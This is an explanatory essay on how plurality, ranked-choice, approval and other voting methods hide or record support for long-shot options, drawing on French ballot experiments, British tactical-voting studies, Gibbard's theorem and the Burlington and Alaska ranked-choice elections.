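# How voting and consultation methods reveal or hide support for options thought unable to win

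## Why support for an unlikely option goes unrecorded

A vote total shows how people voted, which can differ greatly from what they think of the options. In the first round of the 2012 French presidential election, the Green candidate, Eva Joly, received 2.31% of the votes, but 26.69% of voters approved of her on an experimental ballot that let them mark as many candidates as they liked. Parties and newspapers still treat totals as measures of opinion, and so do many of the voters who must decide next time whether an option deserves serious thought. The same problem affects committee votes, opinion polls and public consultations, including any that ask how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence.

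The approval figure comes from *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014). The researchers set up extra polling stations beside the official ones in three French localities, where 2,340 of that day's 4,319 voters also filled in experimental ballots. They kept the 1,294 ballots whose owners said how they had officially voted, and reweighted them to match the national result. People who did not vote for their favourite account for only part of Joly's gap. Participants approved 2.58 candidates each on average, so many of her approvals probably came from people who liked somebody else at least as much. But in Strasbourg, where participants also graded every candidate from 0 to 20, 8.8% of the ballots came from people who had officially voted for a candidate they graded lower than someone else. Another 13.1% came from people who gave their official choice and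 at least one other candidate the same top grade, so their motive is harder to tell.

### Three causes of missing support

Sincere support is the support people would express if they did not care how it affected the result or how others reacted. Nobody observes it directly, but a survey can come close by asking for opinions that have no effect on the result. *Dataset Description*, by Lebon, Baujard and colleagues, documents one such survey of 1,972 people in France in 2022. Participants filled in several kinds of ballot and also gave their "sincere" opinion of each candidate on a scale from 0 to 20.

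Viability is how likely participants think an option is to win, and they can be wrong. A long shot is an option that most participants expect to lose, whatever its real support. Desertion means voting for a stronger option instead of a preferred long shot.

Voters desert their favourite party when they expect a vote for it to be wasted. YouGov's *What is the tactical voting landscape in February 2026?* (2026) shows the scale of this in Britain. The poll asked people how they would vote if only two named parties could win their seat. When the two parties were Labour, then in government, and the right-wing Reform UK, 35% chose Labour. Only 13 of those 35 points came from people who already intended to vote Labour, while 7 came from Green supporters and 6 from Liberal Democrats. An official count in such a seat would record all 35 points as Labour votes. When the two parties were the Greens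 and Reform, 42% chose the Greens.

Delemazure, Freeman and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds*, looked for voters deserting smaller parties at the 2024 European election in France, where a party needs 5% of the vote to win any seat. They asked people how they intended to vote and how they would rank the parties if the ballot allowed it. Between 5% and 29% of voters ranked a smaller party first but intended to vote for a larger one. The range is wide, and the researchers recruited the larger of their two samples through social media.

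People may also keep quiet for reasons that have little to do with who wins. In a show of hands, or a consultation that publishes names, supporting an unpopular position can damage someone's standing with colleagues or an employer. Sometimes many people hold a view while wrongly believing that few others do, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. A secret ballot removes the fear of being identified but does much less to correct this mistaken belief, because voters who underestimate how many people share a view will usually underestimate its chance of winning too, and may then vote for something else.

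Finally, the option may not be on the ballot. In October 2026 the Green share in the London seat of Holborn and St Pancras rose to 32.8%, from 10.4% two years earlier, and the party announced that it had trebled its share. Kellner (2026), in *The figures that make Sagal Abdi-Wali's victory remarkable*, points out that an independent, Andrew Feinstein, had taken 18.9% in the earlier contest and had now stood aside in favour of the Green candidate. Adding the two earlier shares gives 29.3% and leaves a true rise of 3.5 points. Because Feinstein was not on the 2026 ballot, the result doesn't show how many people would still have preferred him.

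Other options never reach a ballot because nobody puts them forward. A better ballot can reduce desertion, but it cannot record support for an option it does not list. Delemazure and colleagues include discouraging new parties from forming among the drawbacks of electoral thresholds. Baujard and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their experiment, which took the list of candidates as given, although a different voting rule might have drawn different parties with different platforms.

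Some options would lose even if all their supporters voted for them, while others lose only because supporters expect defeat and desert them. Observers cannot tell these cases apart until something tests the forecast of defeat. In 2024, the Greens finished third in Gorton and Denton, a parliamentary seat in Greater Manchester that Labour won by 37 points. In February 2026, they won the seat in a by-election, a vote to fill a single vacant seat. It was their first by-election victory, and according to The Political Quarterly, it contradicted the argument that voting Green would split the left and let Reform win. The Greens were partly helped by the absence of the Workers Party, which had received 10.3% in 2024 but did not stand in the by-election.

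*Greens overtake Labour in sensational poll* (Coates, 2026) reported in early March that the Greens had gained four points nationally to reach 21%. Anthony Wells of YouGov, which ran the poll, attributed the gain to the party looking more viable and less of a wasted vote. Publicity from the by-election also played a large part, so the four points do not isolate the effect of perceived viability. The gain did not permanently settle the question of viability, since Labour defeated the Green leader in the Holborn contest in October (ABC News, *UK's Labour wins a special election*, 2026).

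### What a voter gives up under each ballot

How much it costs to support a long shot depends on the form of the ballot and on the way officials count it.

- Under plurality voting each voter names one option, and the most-named option wins. Britain elects its members of parliament this way. A vote for a long shot gives up all influence over the contest between the front-runners.
- Under ranked-choice voting, or instant-runoff voting, voters rank the options. The count eliminates the option in last place and transfers its ballots to the next choice on each, until one option has a majority. The voter gives up little if the long shot goes out early, but a long shot that survives can push out the compromise option that the voter would have needed later.
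- Under approval voting each voter marks every option they accept, and the most-marked option wins. A voter can therefore mark one option or several. A mark for the long shot takes nothing away from a mark for a front-runner, but someone who marks both gives up any say between the two.
- Under score voting, which researchers also call range or evaluative voting, each voter grades every option on a fixed scale. The highest total wins. A high grade for the long shot leaves the other grades untouched; the sacrifice comes when a voter wants to show the long shot ahead of an acceptable front-runner, and has to grade the front-runner lower to do so.
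- Under quadratic voting people spend a fixed budget of credits on votes, and n votes on one matter cost n² credits. With 100 credits a person can cast ten votes on one matter, or five on each of four. Whatever goes to a long shot is no longer available for anything else on the list.

Straw polls and conditional pledges, which are not voting rules, reduce the risk of supporting an unlikely option in another way. A straw poll is a non-binding vote that a group takes to learn where its members stand before it decides anything. Nobody wastes a vote in it, though a supporter may still worry about who is watching. A conditional pledge is a promise to act that binds only if enough others make the same promise, so someone who signs one for an apparently hopeless cause gives up very little if the cause fails.

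### An example with one hundred voters

This example compares the rules using the same opinions. One hundred voters, in four groups, choose among L (the long shot), M and R.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | L | M | R |
| 8 | M | L | R |
| 13 | M | R | L |
| 45 | R | M | L |

Suppose the group votes on the options two at a time. M beats L by 66 to 34, because only the 34 voters in the top row prefer L. M beats R by 55 to 45, because only the 45 voters in the bottom row prefer R. R beats L by 58 to 42, because L gets only its own 34 voters and the 8 who rank it second.

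M is therefore the Condorcet winner, meaning that it would beat every other option in a two-way vote. But it is the first choice of only 21 people, the fewest of the three options. L loses both of its two-way votes even if all its supporters vote for it, so the people who expect it to lose are right. Yet 34 of the 100 people like L best, and anyone studying the group's opinions would want to know about them, even if L never had a chance.

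### Why no rule removes the incentive entirely

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that, apart from trivial cases, no ballot design removes every reason for voters to desert the option they prefer. If a voting rule allows three or more results, involves no chance and gives no single voter the power to dictate the result, the best ballot for some voters can depend on how others vote.

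Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, defines a dominant strategy as one that serves a voter's preferences at least as well as any alternative, whatever everyone else does. In an election, a strategy is a way of filling in the ballot. A dictator is a person who can bring about any possible result alone by choosing the right strategy. Gibbard proved that if a procedure guarantees everyone a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences, and at least three results can occur, then the procedure has a dictator. His proof covers any procedure without chance in which individual choices determine a result, including rankings, graded ballots and credit budgets.

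Under plurality voting, each of the 34 voters who rank L, M, R does best by voting for L if the other ballots leave L and R tied for the lead, and for M if they leave M and R tied. Approval voting lets the voter mark both L and M. Marking M helps if M and R are tied, but it gives up the voter's influence if L and M are tied. Under either method, the best ballot depends on which tie is likelier, so the voter has to rely on beliefs about which options are viable.

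The theorem does not cover votes between two options or methods that use chance. With only two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to misreport, because a vote for the preferred option can never hurt it. If officials draw one ballot at random and elect the option it names, every voter does best to name their true favourite, but this method occasionally elects something that hardly anyone wants.

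The theorem is also weaker than it may sound. As Vlek stresses, a manipulable rule is one that cannot guarantee that manipulation never benefits a voter, and real voters may lack the information to manipulate or may have scruples about it. Rules differ a great deal in how often voters can manipulate them and how much they gain by doing so.

Delemazure and colleagues give an example with seven voters in which a party needs three votes to enter parliament. Three voters support party B, three support party C, and the seventh prefers A, then B. If ballots name a single party, a vote for A is lost, so the seventh voter does better to name B. If voters can rank the parties, and ballots for a party below the threshold pass to the next choice, the same voter can put A first and still add to B's share. Ranking removes the incentive to abandon A in this case, though the theorem implies that such incentives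 remain in other cases. When choosing a voting method, it is therefore useful to ask which incentives each rule creates and how strong they are.

### Recording support and choosing a winner

A voting rule can choose a winner well but record support badly, or the reverse. If L's 34 supporters all vote for M in a plurality vote, M, the option that wins the two-way votes, wins by 55 to 45, but the published total for L is zero. If they all vote for L, the total for L is exactly right, but R wins although a majority prefers M.

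The French experiments show the same pattern in real data. In 2012 François Hollande came first in the official vote, in the approval vote and on all three graded scales that Baujard and colleagues tried, so comparing only the winners would have shown no difference between the rules. But Joly's share was more than eleven times as large under approval voting as in the official count.

The size of this distortion evidently depends on the election as well as on the voting rule. In *2022 French Presidential Election*, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2025) again found the same winner under every method they tested, this time with a representative sample. But the ranking of the candidates was also fairly stable between the official vote and two of the alternatives. They describe this as a clear break with the French experiments since 2002, and relate it to a change in how voters see the candidates.

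Much research on voting is only about who wins. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026), for example, concludes that ranked-choice voting rarely elects the weakest candidate in real elections. Many real ballots rank only one candidate, so the analysis has to fill in the rest. Suppose 100 voters rank only A, and among those who rank all three candidates, 30 choose A, B, C and 20 choose A, C, B. The method treats 60 of the 100 short ballots as A, B, C and 40 as A, C, B. This is a reasonable way to judge winners, but it would be circular as a measure of support for B and C, because the 100 voters expressed no preference between them.

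## Plurality voting and the wasted-vote argument

People who support a long shot in a plurality election often hear that they are wasting their votes. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A vote matters only through its effect on who wins.
2. One vote changes who wins only if it makes or breaks a tie for first place.
3. A tie between the two front-runners is far likelier than any tie that involves the long shot.
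4. A supporter of the long shot should therefore vote for the front-runner they like better.

The statement about ties follows from how officials count plurality ballots. The claims about what voters care about and which ties are likely are open to dispute. The conclusion also depends on how much the voter likes each option, which the argument leaves out.

### What one vote is worth

Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, supply that step. In their theory, people vote according to how much they like each candidate and how likely they think each pair of candidates is to be in contention. Under plurality voting, the value of a vote for option k is

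V(k) = Σ p(k, j) × (u(k) − u(j)), summed over all rivals j.

Here u(k) is how much the voter would like k to win, and p(k, j) is the pivot probability, the chance that one vote makes or breaks a tie between k and j.

Kawai and Watanabe (2010), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, multiply the formula by one-half to account for ties. If k and j are tied, a coin toss decides between them, so one more vote for k turns an even chance into a certain win. If k is one vote behind, the extra vote turns certain defeat into an even chance. Either way, the voter gains half the difference between u(k) and u(j). The half applies to every option, so it never changes which vote is best, and the sums below omit it.

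Take one of the 34 voters in the earlier example who rank L first, M second and R third. Suppose this voter rates L at 10, M at 6 and R at 0. Suppose also that the pivot probability is 8 in 100,000 for M and R, and 1 in 100,000 for each pair that includes L. In hundred-thousandths of a point, the three possible votes are worth:

- for L: 1 × (10 − 0) + 1 × (10 − 6) = 14
- for M: 8 × (6 − 0) + 1 × (6 − 10) = 44
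- for R: 8 × (0 − 6) + 1 × (0 − 10) = −58

The voter should switch from L to M. But a voter who rates M at only 2 gets 18 from voting for L and 8 from voting for M, and should stay with L, even though L is just as unlikely to win. With these probabilities, a voter should switch only if they rate M above 3. The first voter, who rates M at 6, should also stay with L if a tie between L and R were more than half as likely as a tie between M and R.

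The figure of 8 in 100,000 is realistic. Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, estimated it for the two leading candidates in Oxford West and Abingdon, a British seat that the Conservatives narrowly took from the Liberal Democrats in 2010. They modelled the plausible results, given how far forecasts usually miss. In Colne Valley, where the Conservatives won more comfortably that year and Labour finished just behind the Liberal Democrats, a tie between Labour and the Conservatives was only slightly less likely than one between the Liberal Democrats and the Conservatives. Labour supporters there who liked the Liberal Democrats almost as much as Labour would have gained by switching to them, but those who disliked the Liberal Democrats almost as much as they disliked the Conservatives did better to vote Labour.

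### How an expected defeat comes about

Voters have to guess which ties are likely, and their guesses affect the result. Myerson and Weber define a voting equilibrium as a result that justifies the beliefs on which people voted. The hundred voters have more than one:

| What the voters believe | L | M | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular; all vote for their first choice | 34 | 21 | 45 | R |
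| L cannot win | 0 | 55 | 45 | M |
| M cannot win | 42 | 0 | 58 | R |

If everyone believes that L cannot win, L gets no votes, which looks like proof that hardly anyone wanted it. If everyone holds the same opinions but believes that M cannot win, M's 21 supporters split between L and R. M then gets no votes, although it would beat either rival in a two-way vote.

Kawai and Watanabe note that the theory also allows the second and third candidates to finish level. In the example, that would be roughly R 45, M 28 and L 27. Neither M nor L looks beaten, so their supporters have no obvious candidate to unite behind, and R wins although 55 of the 100 voters prefer M to R.

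The French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued in 1954 that plurality elections tend to produce two main parties, partly because voters abandon the less popular candidates. In 1997 Gary Cox studied the same behaviour as a coordination problem. Supporters of several trailing candidates gain by uniting behind one of them, which is easier when they know who is ahead.

Polls provide some of that knowledge, with mixed effects. A poll of first choices among the hundred voters would put M last on 21 and encourage people to dismiss the Condorcet winner. *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2017) reviews several studies of information and coordination. Hall and Snyder found that better information in American primaries reduced the votes and donations that went to candidates with little chance. Anagol and Fujiwara found that candidates who came second were substantially more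 likely to run in the next election, and to win it, than candidates who came a close third. These candidates had almost equal support, so finishing position itself seems to affect whom people later regard as viable.

Early models of strategic voting predict that a third candidate loses every vote, which rarely happens. In *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, Myatt (2007) traces this prediction to the assumption that voters have no real uncertainty about how much support each candidate has. In his model, voters are uncertain about this, and more than two candidates keep some votes.

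### Reasons to vote for a likely loser

Under the formula, voters gain very little by deserting a favourite. Among nearly 25,000 British survey respondents, the largest gain Eggers and Vivyan found was about 0.0008 of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Even slight satisfaction from voting for a favourite could easily outweigh that. Political scientists call voting for the sake of this satisfaction expressive voting.

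French parliamentary and local elections can be used to test for it. The top two candidates in the first round always qualify for the second, and a third qualifies only with votes from more than 12.5% of registered citizens. Pons and Tricaud (2018) compared races where the third candidate just cleared this threshold with races where the third candidate just missed it, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Their supplement (2018) lists 7,257 races between 1978 and 2015.

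*Expressive voting and its costs* (Pons, Tricaud and McIntyre, 2019) reports that having a third candidate in the second round raised the share of registered citizens who voted for any candidate by 7.8 percentage points and cut the combined share of the top two by 6.9 points. So some of the third candidate's voters would otherwise have stayed at home or spoiled their ballots, and others would have voted for a front-runner. In 19.2% of the races, the third candidate's presence caused the ideologically closer front-runner to lose, although most of the third candidate's voters preferred that front-runner to the winner.

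According to the 2017 draft, the 19.2% comes from a narrower set of races in which all three candidates belonged to different political camps, the third stood to the left or right of both others, and the first-round results gave the third little chance. Switching was equally strong where the third candidate was very unlikely to finish in the top two, so misplaced hope doesn't explain it well. Because the researchers used official results, they did not have to rely on voters' accounts of their own preferences, but they had to infer voters' motives. In *Expressive vs. strategic voters*, Spenkuch (2018) tested both explanations on German elections and found that neither accounted for the main patterns and that voters do not divide neatly into sincere and strategic types.

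Other people vote for a likely loser because they want to influence something beyond the current result. *A Theory of Protest Voting* (Myatt, 2012) describes three such aims, which the economist Thomas Piketty distinguished in 2000. Voters may want to move the main parties' policies, to learn which candidates they could unite behind next time, or to change other people's opinions and therefore their future votes. Micael Castanheira argued in 2003 that two parties' results alone do not show where the typical voter stands, so losers' vote shares carry extra information. In the example, M's leaders could not tell from a 55 to 45 win over R whether their voters would like them to move towards L, but a count with L on 34 would give them a very good idea.

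Even supporters of a front-runner sometimes vote for a long shot to put pressure on their own side. In Myatt's model, they want their candidate to win, but by a small enough margin that she drops an unpopular policy. Suppose 100 such supporters vote, she needs 45 of their votes to win, and she will drop the policy if she gets fewer than 70. The protest works if between 31 and 55 of them vote for the long shot, but she loses if more do.

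Voters have more reason to desert a candidate when others do, whereas protest voting becomes riskier as more people join in. Myatt (2017), in the published version, concludes that a single-issue party's vote can fall as real enthusiasm for its cause rises, because voters who expect a large protest return to the main candidate to keep it from going too far. *Protest voting in the laboratory* (2020) found this offsetting effect in an experiment, but it was weaker than the theory predicts, so protest candidates still gained when more people supported their cause. In another experiment, Feltham, Schram and Sloof (2025), in *The Role of Opinion Polls in Coordination Amongst Protest Voters*, found that opinion polls made successful protests more likely. They suggest that Conservatives who voted for the UK Independence Party may be a real example of a successful protest, since the government agreed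 to a referendum on membership of the European Union and many of these voters then returned to the Conservatives.

Supporters of a long shot can also threaten to withhold votes from a front-runner who ignores them. To beat R's 45 votes, M needs 25 of L's 34 supporters, so eleven who refuse to switch can make M lose. This gives M's leaders a reason to offer them something, but the leaders know that if M and R are close on election day, most of those eleven would do better to vote for M. If the eleven carry out their threat once and R wins, M's leaders may take them more seriously next time. French parties often negotiate over such matters. According to Pons and colleagues, when the third candidate belongs to the same camp as a front-runner, the parties usually agree that the third will drop out. The second-round count then records no support for that candidate.

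### Why one mark is hard to read

People can make the same mark on a plurality ballot for different reasons. When everyone expects L to lose, 21 of M's 55 votes come from people who like M best and 34 from people who like L best. A vote for L may come from an L supporter or from an M supporter who wants to influence M's policies. *A Taxonomy of Protest Voting* adds other possibilities, including votes for extreme or frivolous parties and deliberately spoiled ballots.

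Franklin, Niemi and Whitten studied British voters who did not vote for their first choice in 1987. According to Myatt, the study found that about half had abandoned a trailing candidate and half had turned away from one of the two leaders. Because these shifts went in opposite directions, the vote totals may show little sign of either. A party leader who sees a small rise in a long shot's vote cannot tell whether more people support its cause or the same supporters have become less willing to desert it.

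### How many voters desert

Published estimates of the share of voters who desert a preferred candidate they think cannot win range from under 2% to about 60%. Much of this gap comes from whether researchers count deserters as a share of all voters or only of those who have something to gain by deserting.

Fieldhouse and Fisher (2026), in *From strategic voters to strategic options*, used a survey panel of more than 60,000 voters that covered four British general elections between 2015 and 2024. Participants said how much they liked each party and how likely each was to win locally. A party counted as a strategic option if a voter did not like it best but thought it better placed than their favourite to defeat a party they liked less. About 28% of voters had such an option, and 39% of those voted for it, which comes to 10.9% of all votes. Fieldhouse and Fisher report that in earlier studies,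 between about 30% and 60% of people with such an opportunity took it.

When Fieldhouse and Fisher repeated the analysis with only the three leading parties in each seat, as much earlier research had done, the overall figure fell to 5.7%. The narrower analysis misses many people who desert small parties, the voters who matter most for long shots. The Greens were the preferred party of 48% of strategic voters, so about 5 in every 100 votes came from someone who liked the Greens best but voted strategically. Strategic voting rose from 6.5% of votes in 2015 to 14.7% in 2024.

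The method infers strategy from ratings, so some of these voters may have had other motives. But asking people directly probably misses some who deserted their preferred party. Only 36.4% of those who voted for a strategic option said they preferred another party with no chance of winning locally. Many others called their choice the best party even though they had rated another higher. Fieldhouse and Fisher suggest that some voters are so used to ruling out small parties that they no longer think of their vote as strategic.

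Eggers and Vivyan reached a similar figure by calculating the actual chances of ties, rather than relying on voters' beliefs about them, for 24,923 respondents at the 2005, 2010 and 2015 elections. About a third would have gained by voting for someone other than their favourite. Of these, 38.7% cast the most useful vote of that kind, compared with 3.5% of the other respondents. Among the tenth of voters with the most to gain, about half deserted their favourite.

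In German federal elections, each voter casts one vote for a party list, which largely determines the national distribution of seats, and another for a local candidate under plurality rule. *On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch 2013) uses the list vote as a measure of true preferences and compares precincts within the same district in 2005 and 2009. If no supporters deserted a hopeless candidate, the candidate's share would rise one for one with the party's list share across precincts, and if all of them did, it would stay at zero. The observed relationship implied that about 35% of voters abandon a favourite who is out of the race. Voters were more likely to do so when they found one of the contenders acceptable, which supports a strategic explanation. Without desertion, about one district in ten would have had a different winner. However, some people may also desert small parties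 on the list vote because of Germany's 5% threshold, and the comparison would miss them.

In the published version of their study of Japan (2013), Kawai and Watanabe estimate that 63.4% to 84.9% of voters are strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% voted for someone other than their favourite. The second figure is lower because a strategic voter whose favourite is a front-runner votes for that favourite, just as a sincere voter would. To separate the two types, the researchers compared similar towns in different districts. A liberal town in a conservative district may vote for the centrist, while a similar town in a liberal district votes for the liberal. They had to estimate preferences from the characteristics of each town's population, and their model allows several possible results for the same preferences, so they give ranges.

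The choice of denominator doesn't fully explain why estimates differ. The Japanese estimate of strategic voters is about twice the German share who abandon a hopeless favourite, although both concern people who are willing to desert. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the two countries, and some the assumptions researchers have to make about preferences they cannot observe. Survey design can also change the estimate, by as much as a factor of seven in work by Alvarez and Nagler that Spenkuch cites.

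Plurality voting hides support unevenly because some groups abandon long-shot candidates more than others. Among voters in Eggers and Vivyan's data who stood to gain from voting strategically, 41% of those aged 60 or over cast the most useful vote, compared with 32% of those under 30. The figures were 43% for the highest income group and 37% for the lowest. A long shot popular with pensioners therefore probably loses a larger share of its supporters than one equally popular with students. *Who Votes More Strategically? Evidence from Canada* also found more strategic voting among richer people and, unlike the British study, among the better educated. These gaps are small compared with differences in turnout. In Britain, the difference in turnout between young and old mattered about ten times as much as the difference in strategic voting.

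### Does a first round make sincere voting safe?

Many countries elect presidents in two rounds, on the theory that people can vote for their favourite in the first and against the worst option in the second. But the wasted-vote argument still applies to the first round, because a vote can help decide who reaches the runoff. Many expected the Socialist Lionel Jospin to reach the second round of the 2002 French presidential election, but in a field of 16 candidates he lost his place to the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen, who had 16.9% of the vote. Left-wing voters who chose smaller parties had good reason to regret not voting for Jospin.

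*Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* (2023) compared surveys of 74,063 participants from presidential elections in 20 countries between 1988 and 2021. It found that voters deserted weak candidates no less in the first round of runoff elections than under plurality, and possibly more. *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections*, by Plutowski, Weitz-Shapiro and Winters, found that Brazilians deserted weak candidates in the first round in 2018 about as often as voters do in single-round elections. *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory*, by Morton and colleagues (2019), also observed similar levels of coordination under both systems.

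Fujiwara's study of Brazilian mayoral elections supports the opposite conclusion. He compared towns just above and below the population at which the law requires a runoff, and found that voters were more likely to desert third-placed candidates where there was only one round. Pons and Tricaud caution that the rule may also change who decides to stand, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. The evidence gives little reason to read first-round totals, such as Eva Joly's 2.31% in 2012, as sincere support.

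## Ranked-choice voting and when a first place is safe

Ranked-choice voting combines a series of runoffs into one ballot, so voters whose favourite is eliminated still have a say in later rounds. Gibbard's theorem implies that the method cannot always remove the incentive to vote tactically, and the earlier example of a hundred voters shows where it fails to do so. First-choice totals may therefore not be a reliable record of sincere support for long shots. Campaigners for the method often promise that voters can stop thinking tactically. *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?* (Dellis and Kröger, 2024) quotes FairVote, an American group that lobbies for the method, which tells voters that they no longer need to worry about who is likely to win. Britain's Electoral Reform Society has promised "no more tactical voting".

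### Counting the hundred ballots

R starts with 45 first places, L with 34 and M with 21. No option has a majority, so M, in last place, is eliminated. Of M's 21 ballots, 8 have L second and 13 have R second. L rises to 42 and R wins with 58. The 34 people who ranked L first, M second and R third get the option they like least, although M would have beaten R head-to-head by 55 to 45.

If 7 of those 34 people rank M first and L second, the first-place totals become R 45, M 28 and L 27. L is eliminated, its 27 ballots all pass to M, and M beats R by 55 to 45. The seven get their second choice instead of their third by ranking M above their true favourite, which researchers call favourite betrayal. Six such voters would be too few, because L would still lead M by 28 to 27, and an eighth would not change the winner. Under approval voting, a voter never has a reason to leave their true favourite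 unmarked.

The danger depends on how strong L is. Of the hundred voters, 42 prefer both L and M to R. In the table, the number of them who rank L first changes, while every other ballot stays the same.

| L first | M first | R first | Goes out | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 45 | L | M 55, R 45 |
| 27 | 28 | 45 | L | M 55, R 45 |
| 28 | 27 | 45 | M | R 58, L 42 |
| 34 | 21 | 45 | M | R 58, L 42 |

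While L is weaker than M, its supporters can safely rank it first. The risk begins with L's 28th first place, when L can outlast M, the compromise option, but still cannot beat R. The risk would end if L became strong enough to win the final round. There is also no risk if R would beat M anyway.

So the tie that matters most to L's supporters is now the one between L and M to avoid elimination, rather than the one for first place. A voter who wants to act on it has to guess the order in which options will be eliminated and who would win each possible final, which is much harder than guessing which two candidates are ahead.

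Even voters who see the danger have less reason to hide their opinion than they would under plurality, where M needs 25 of L's 34 supporters to beat R, leaving L with 9 votes. Under ranked-choice voting, M needs only 7 of them, and L still records 27 first places.

Ranked ballots also contain information that the official rounds leave out. The rounds show only that M was eliminated with 21 first places, while the full rankings show that M would beat each rival in a two-way vote. Many American election offices publish a cast vote record, an anonymous file of how each ballot ranked the candidates, which anyone can use to make these comparisons.

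### How much voters gain by ranking insincerely

In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, Eggers and Nowacki summarise their Journal of Politics article on how much the incentives to vote strategically differ between plurality and ranked-choice voting. Using the preferences of about 220,000 voters from 160 election surveys, they calculated which ballot would give each voter the best expected result under each rule, and how much better it was than a sincere ballot. They repeated this under different assumptions about how well voters can predict the result and how many others vote strategically.

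When voters have fairly precise beliefs and few others vote strategically, the average gain from strategy is about five times larger under plurality than under ranked-choice voting. The gap widens when voters know less and when more of the others are strategic. It also remains when the voting rule can change people's preferences or the number of parties.

In the same calculations, when voters have precise beliefs and everyone else votes sincerely, the share who could gain from an insincere ballot is higher on average under ranked choice than under plurality, and much higher for some sets of preferences. However, the gain per voter is smaller. These opportunities tend to disappear as beliefs become less precise or other voters become more strategic.

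The example of a hundred voters suggests why other people's strategic voting has opposite effects under the two rules. Under plurality, each supporter who deserts L makes L look more hopeless and gives the next supporter more reason to leave. But under ranked choice, seven insincere ballots are enough to solve the problem, and L's other supporters can then rank L first.

Eggers and Nowacki measured how much voters could gain from voting strategically. Nobody in their data cast a ranked ballot in response to these incentives, so their result leaves open whether voters would notice them.

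### What people do when the calculation is too hard

A common defence of ranked-choice voting is that it is too complicated to manipulate, so people give up and vote sincerely. Dellis and Kröger tested this in a laboratory. Participants were assigned preferences and voted alongside computerised voters whose ballots they could see beforehand. Each person voted in contests of three or four candidates under both ranked choice and the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every candidate placed below them on a ballot. Both rules use the same kind of ballot, but the best vote is easier to find under Borda. Participants faced each set of ballots twice in a row, and had to answer every question correctly in a test of the rules before they could start.

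Complexity did make strategic voting harder. Participants found the best ballot less often under ranked choice than under Borda, and they voted sincerely more often. But only a few ranked-choice ballots were sincere. More often, people used a rule of thumb. The one that complexity encouraged was swapping the top two candidates, which Dellis and Kröger call Lifting. Some also copied the computerised voters' rankings, about equally often under both rules.

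Lifting matters here because voters move their favourite out of first place without working out whether that helps. In a three-way contest, this is otherwise the same as favourite betrayal. If all 34 of L's supporters did it, L would get no first-place votes, just as in a plurality election in which everyone thinks L is hopeless.

Participants also learned less from experience under ranked choice. They would have earned more in the ranked-choice contests if they had cast the same ballots as they did under Borda. People with graduate degrees were better at finding the best ranked-choice ballot, which may mean that hidden support is unevenly spread, as it is under plurality. However, payoffs were more equal under ranked choice than under Borda.

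The experiment is better evidence of how people reason than of how they vote in elections. Participants knew how everyone else had voted and were paid according to the result. Real voters know much less and may enjoy putting a favourite first, which probably makes Lifting rarer in elections than in the laboratory. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that confusion produces honest ballots.

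### Burlington and Alaska

A few real elections have followed the example's pattern. Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by ranked ballot in March 2009. After the minor candidates were eliminated, the Republican Kurt Wright had 3,294 votes, the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss had 2,981 and the Democrat Andy Montroll had 2,554. Montroll was eliminated next, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,313 to 4,061. But the ballots show that Montroll was the Condorcet winner, who would have beaten Kiss head-to-head by about 54% to 46% and Wright by about 56% to 44%.

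Wright's supporters were in the same position as L's. Most of those who ranked Montroll or Kiss preferred Montroll. If about 370 of them had put Montroll first, Wright would have been eliminated and Montroll would have won. Wright was not a long shot, since he led on first choices. Ranking him first worked against his supporters because he had enough support to reach the final round but not enough to win it.

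The same ballots show that gaining first places can make a winner lose. If about 750 Wright voters who had not ranked Montroll above Kiss had moved Kiss up to first place, Wright would have dropped behind Montroll and been eliminated, and Kiss, the actual winner, would have lost the final to Montroll. Dellis and Kröger list this possibility among the reasons why voters find it hard to work out the best ballot. Burlington voted to repeal the system in 2010 and brought it back in stages from 2021.

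Alaska adopted ranked-choice voting in 2020, along with a single primary in which the top four candidates advance regardless of party. It first used the ranked ballot in August 2022, in a special election for its only seat in the US House of Representatives. The Democrat Mary Peltola had about 40% of first choices, the former Republican governor Sarah Palin 31% and another Republican, Nick Begich, 28%. After Begich was eliminated, about half of his ballots went to Palin, 29% to Peltola and 21% to neither. Peltola won the final round with 51.5%.

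Begich would have beaten Peltola head to head by about 53% to 47%, and Palin by about 61% to 39%. Roughly 2,600 Palin supporters who preferred Begich to Peltola could have elected him by ranking him first. Instead, they followed the usual advice to rank their favourite first and an acceptable alternative second, and the candidate they liked least won. Peltola would also have won under plurality if everyone had voted for their first choice.

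Republican politicians tried to avoid a repeat of 2022 in the 2024 race. Nancy Dahlstrom, who had finished behind Begich in the primary with about a fifth of the vote, withdrew so that Republicans could unite, and Begich beat Peltola by about 51% to 49%. Her withdrawal removed the risk that Republicans who ranked her first would help elect Peltola, but it also meant that the November results did not record first-choice support for her. Weaker candidates still faced pressure to withdraw under ranked-choice voting.

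### How common the pattern is

Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2026), in *Simpler Than You Think*, offer evidence that such cases are unusual. They analysed 110 elections: 54 primaries in New York City in 2021, 52 contests in Alaska in 2024 and four multi-winner council elections in Portland, Oregon. They calculated the smallest number of extra ballots each candidate would have needed to win, and checked whether candidates were eliminated in order of how far they were from winning.

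The hundred voters would fail that check, because M goes out first but would need only 14 extra ballots ranking it first to win, while L, which lasts longer, would need 17. In 104 of the 106 single-winner contests, the order of elimination did match how close the options were to winning. Allowing for larger numbers of added ballots lowered that count to 92. Many of these contests were never close to a three-way race, so the figures probably make ranked choice look safer than it is when three options have similar support. The sample also leaves out Alaska's 2022 special election.

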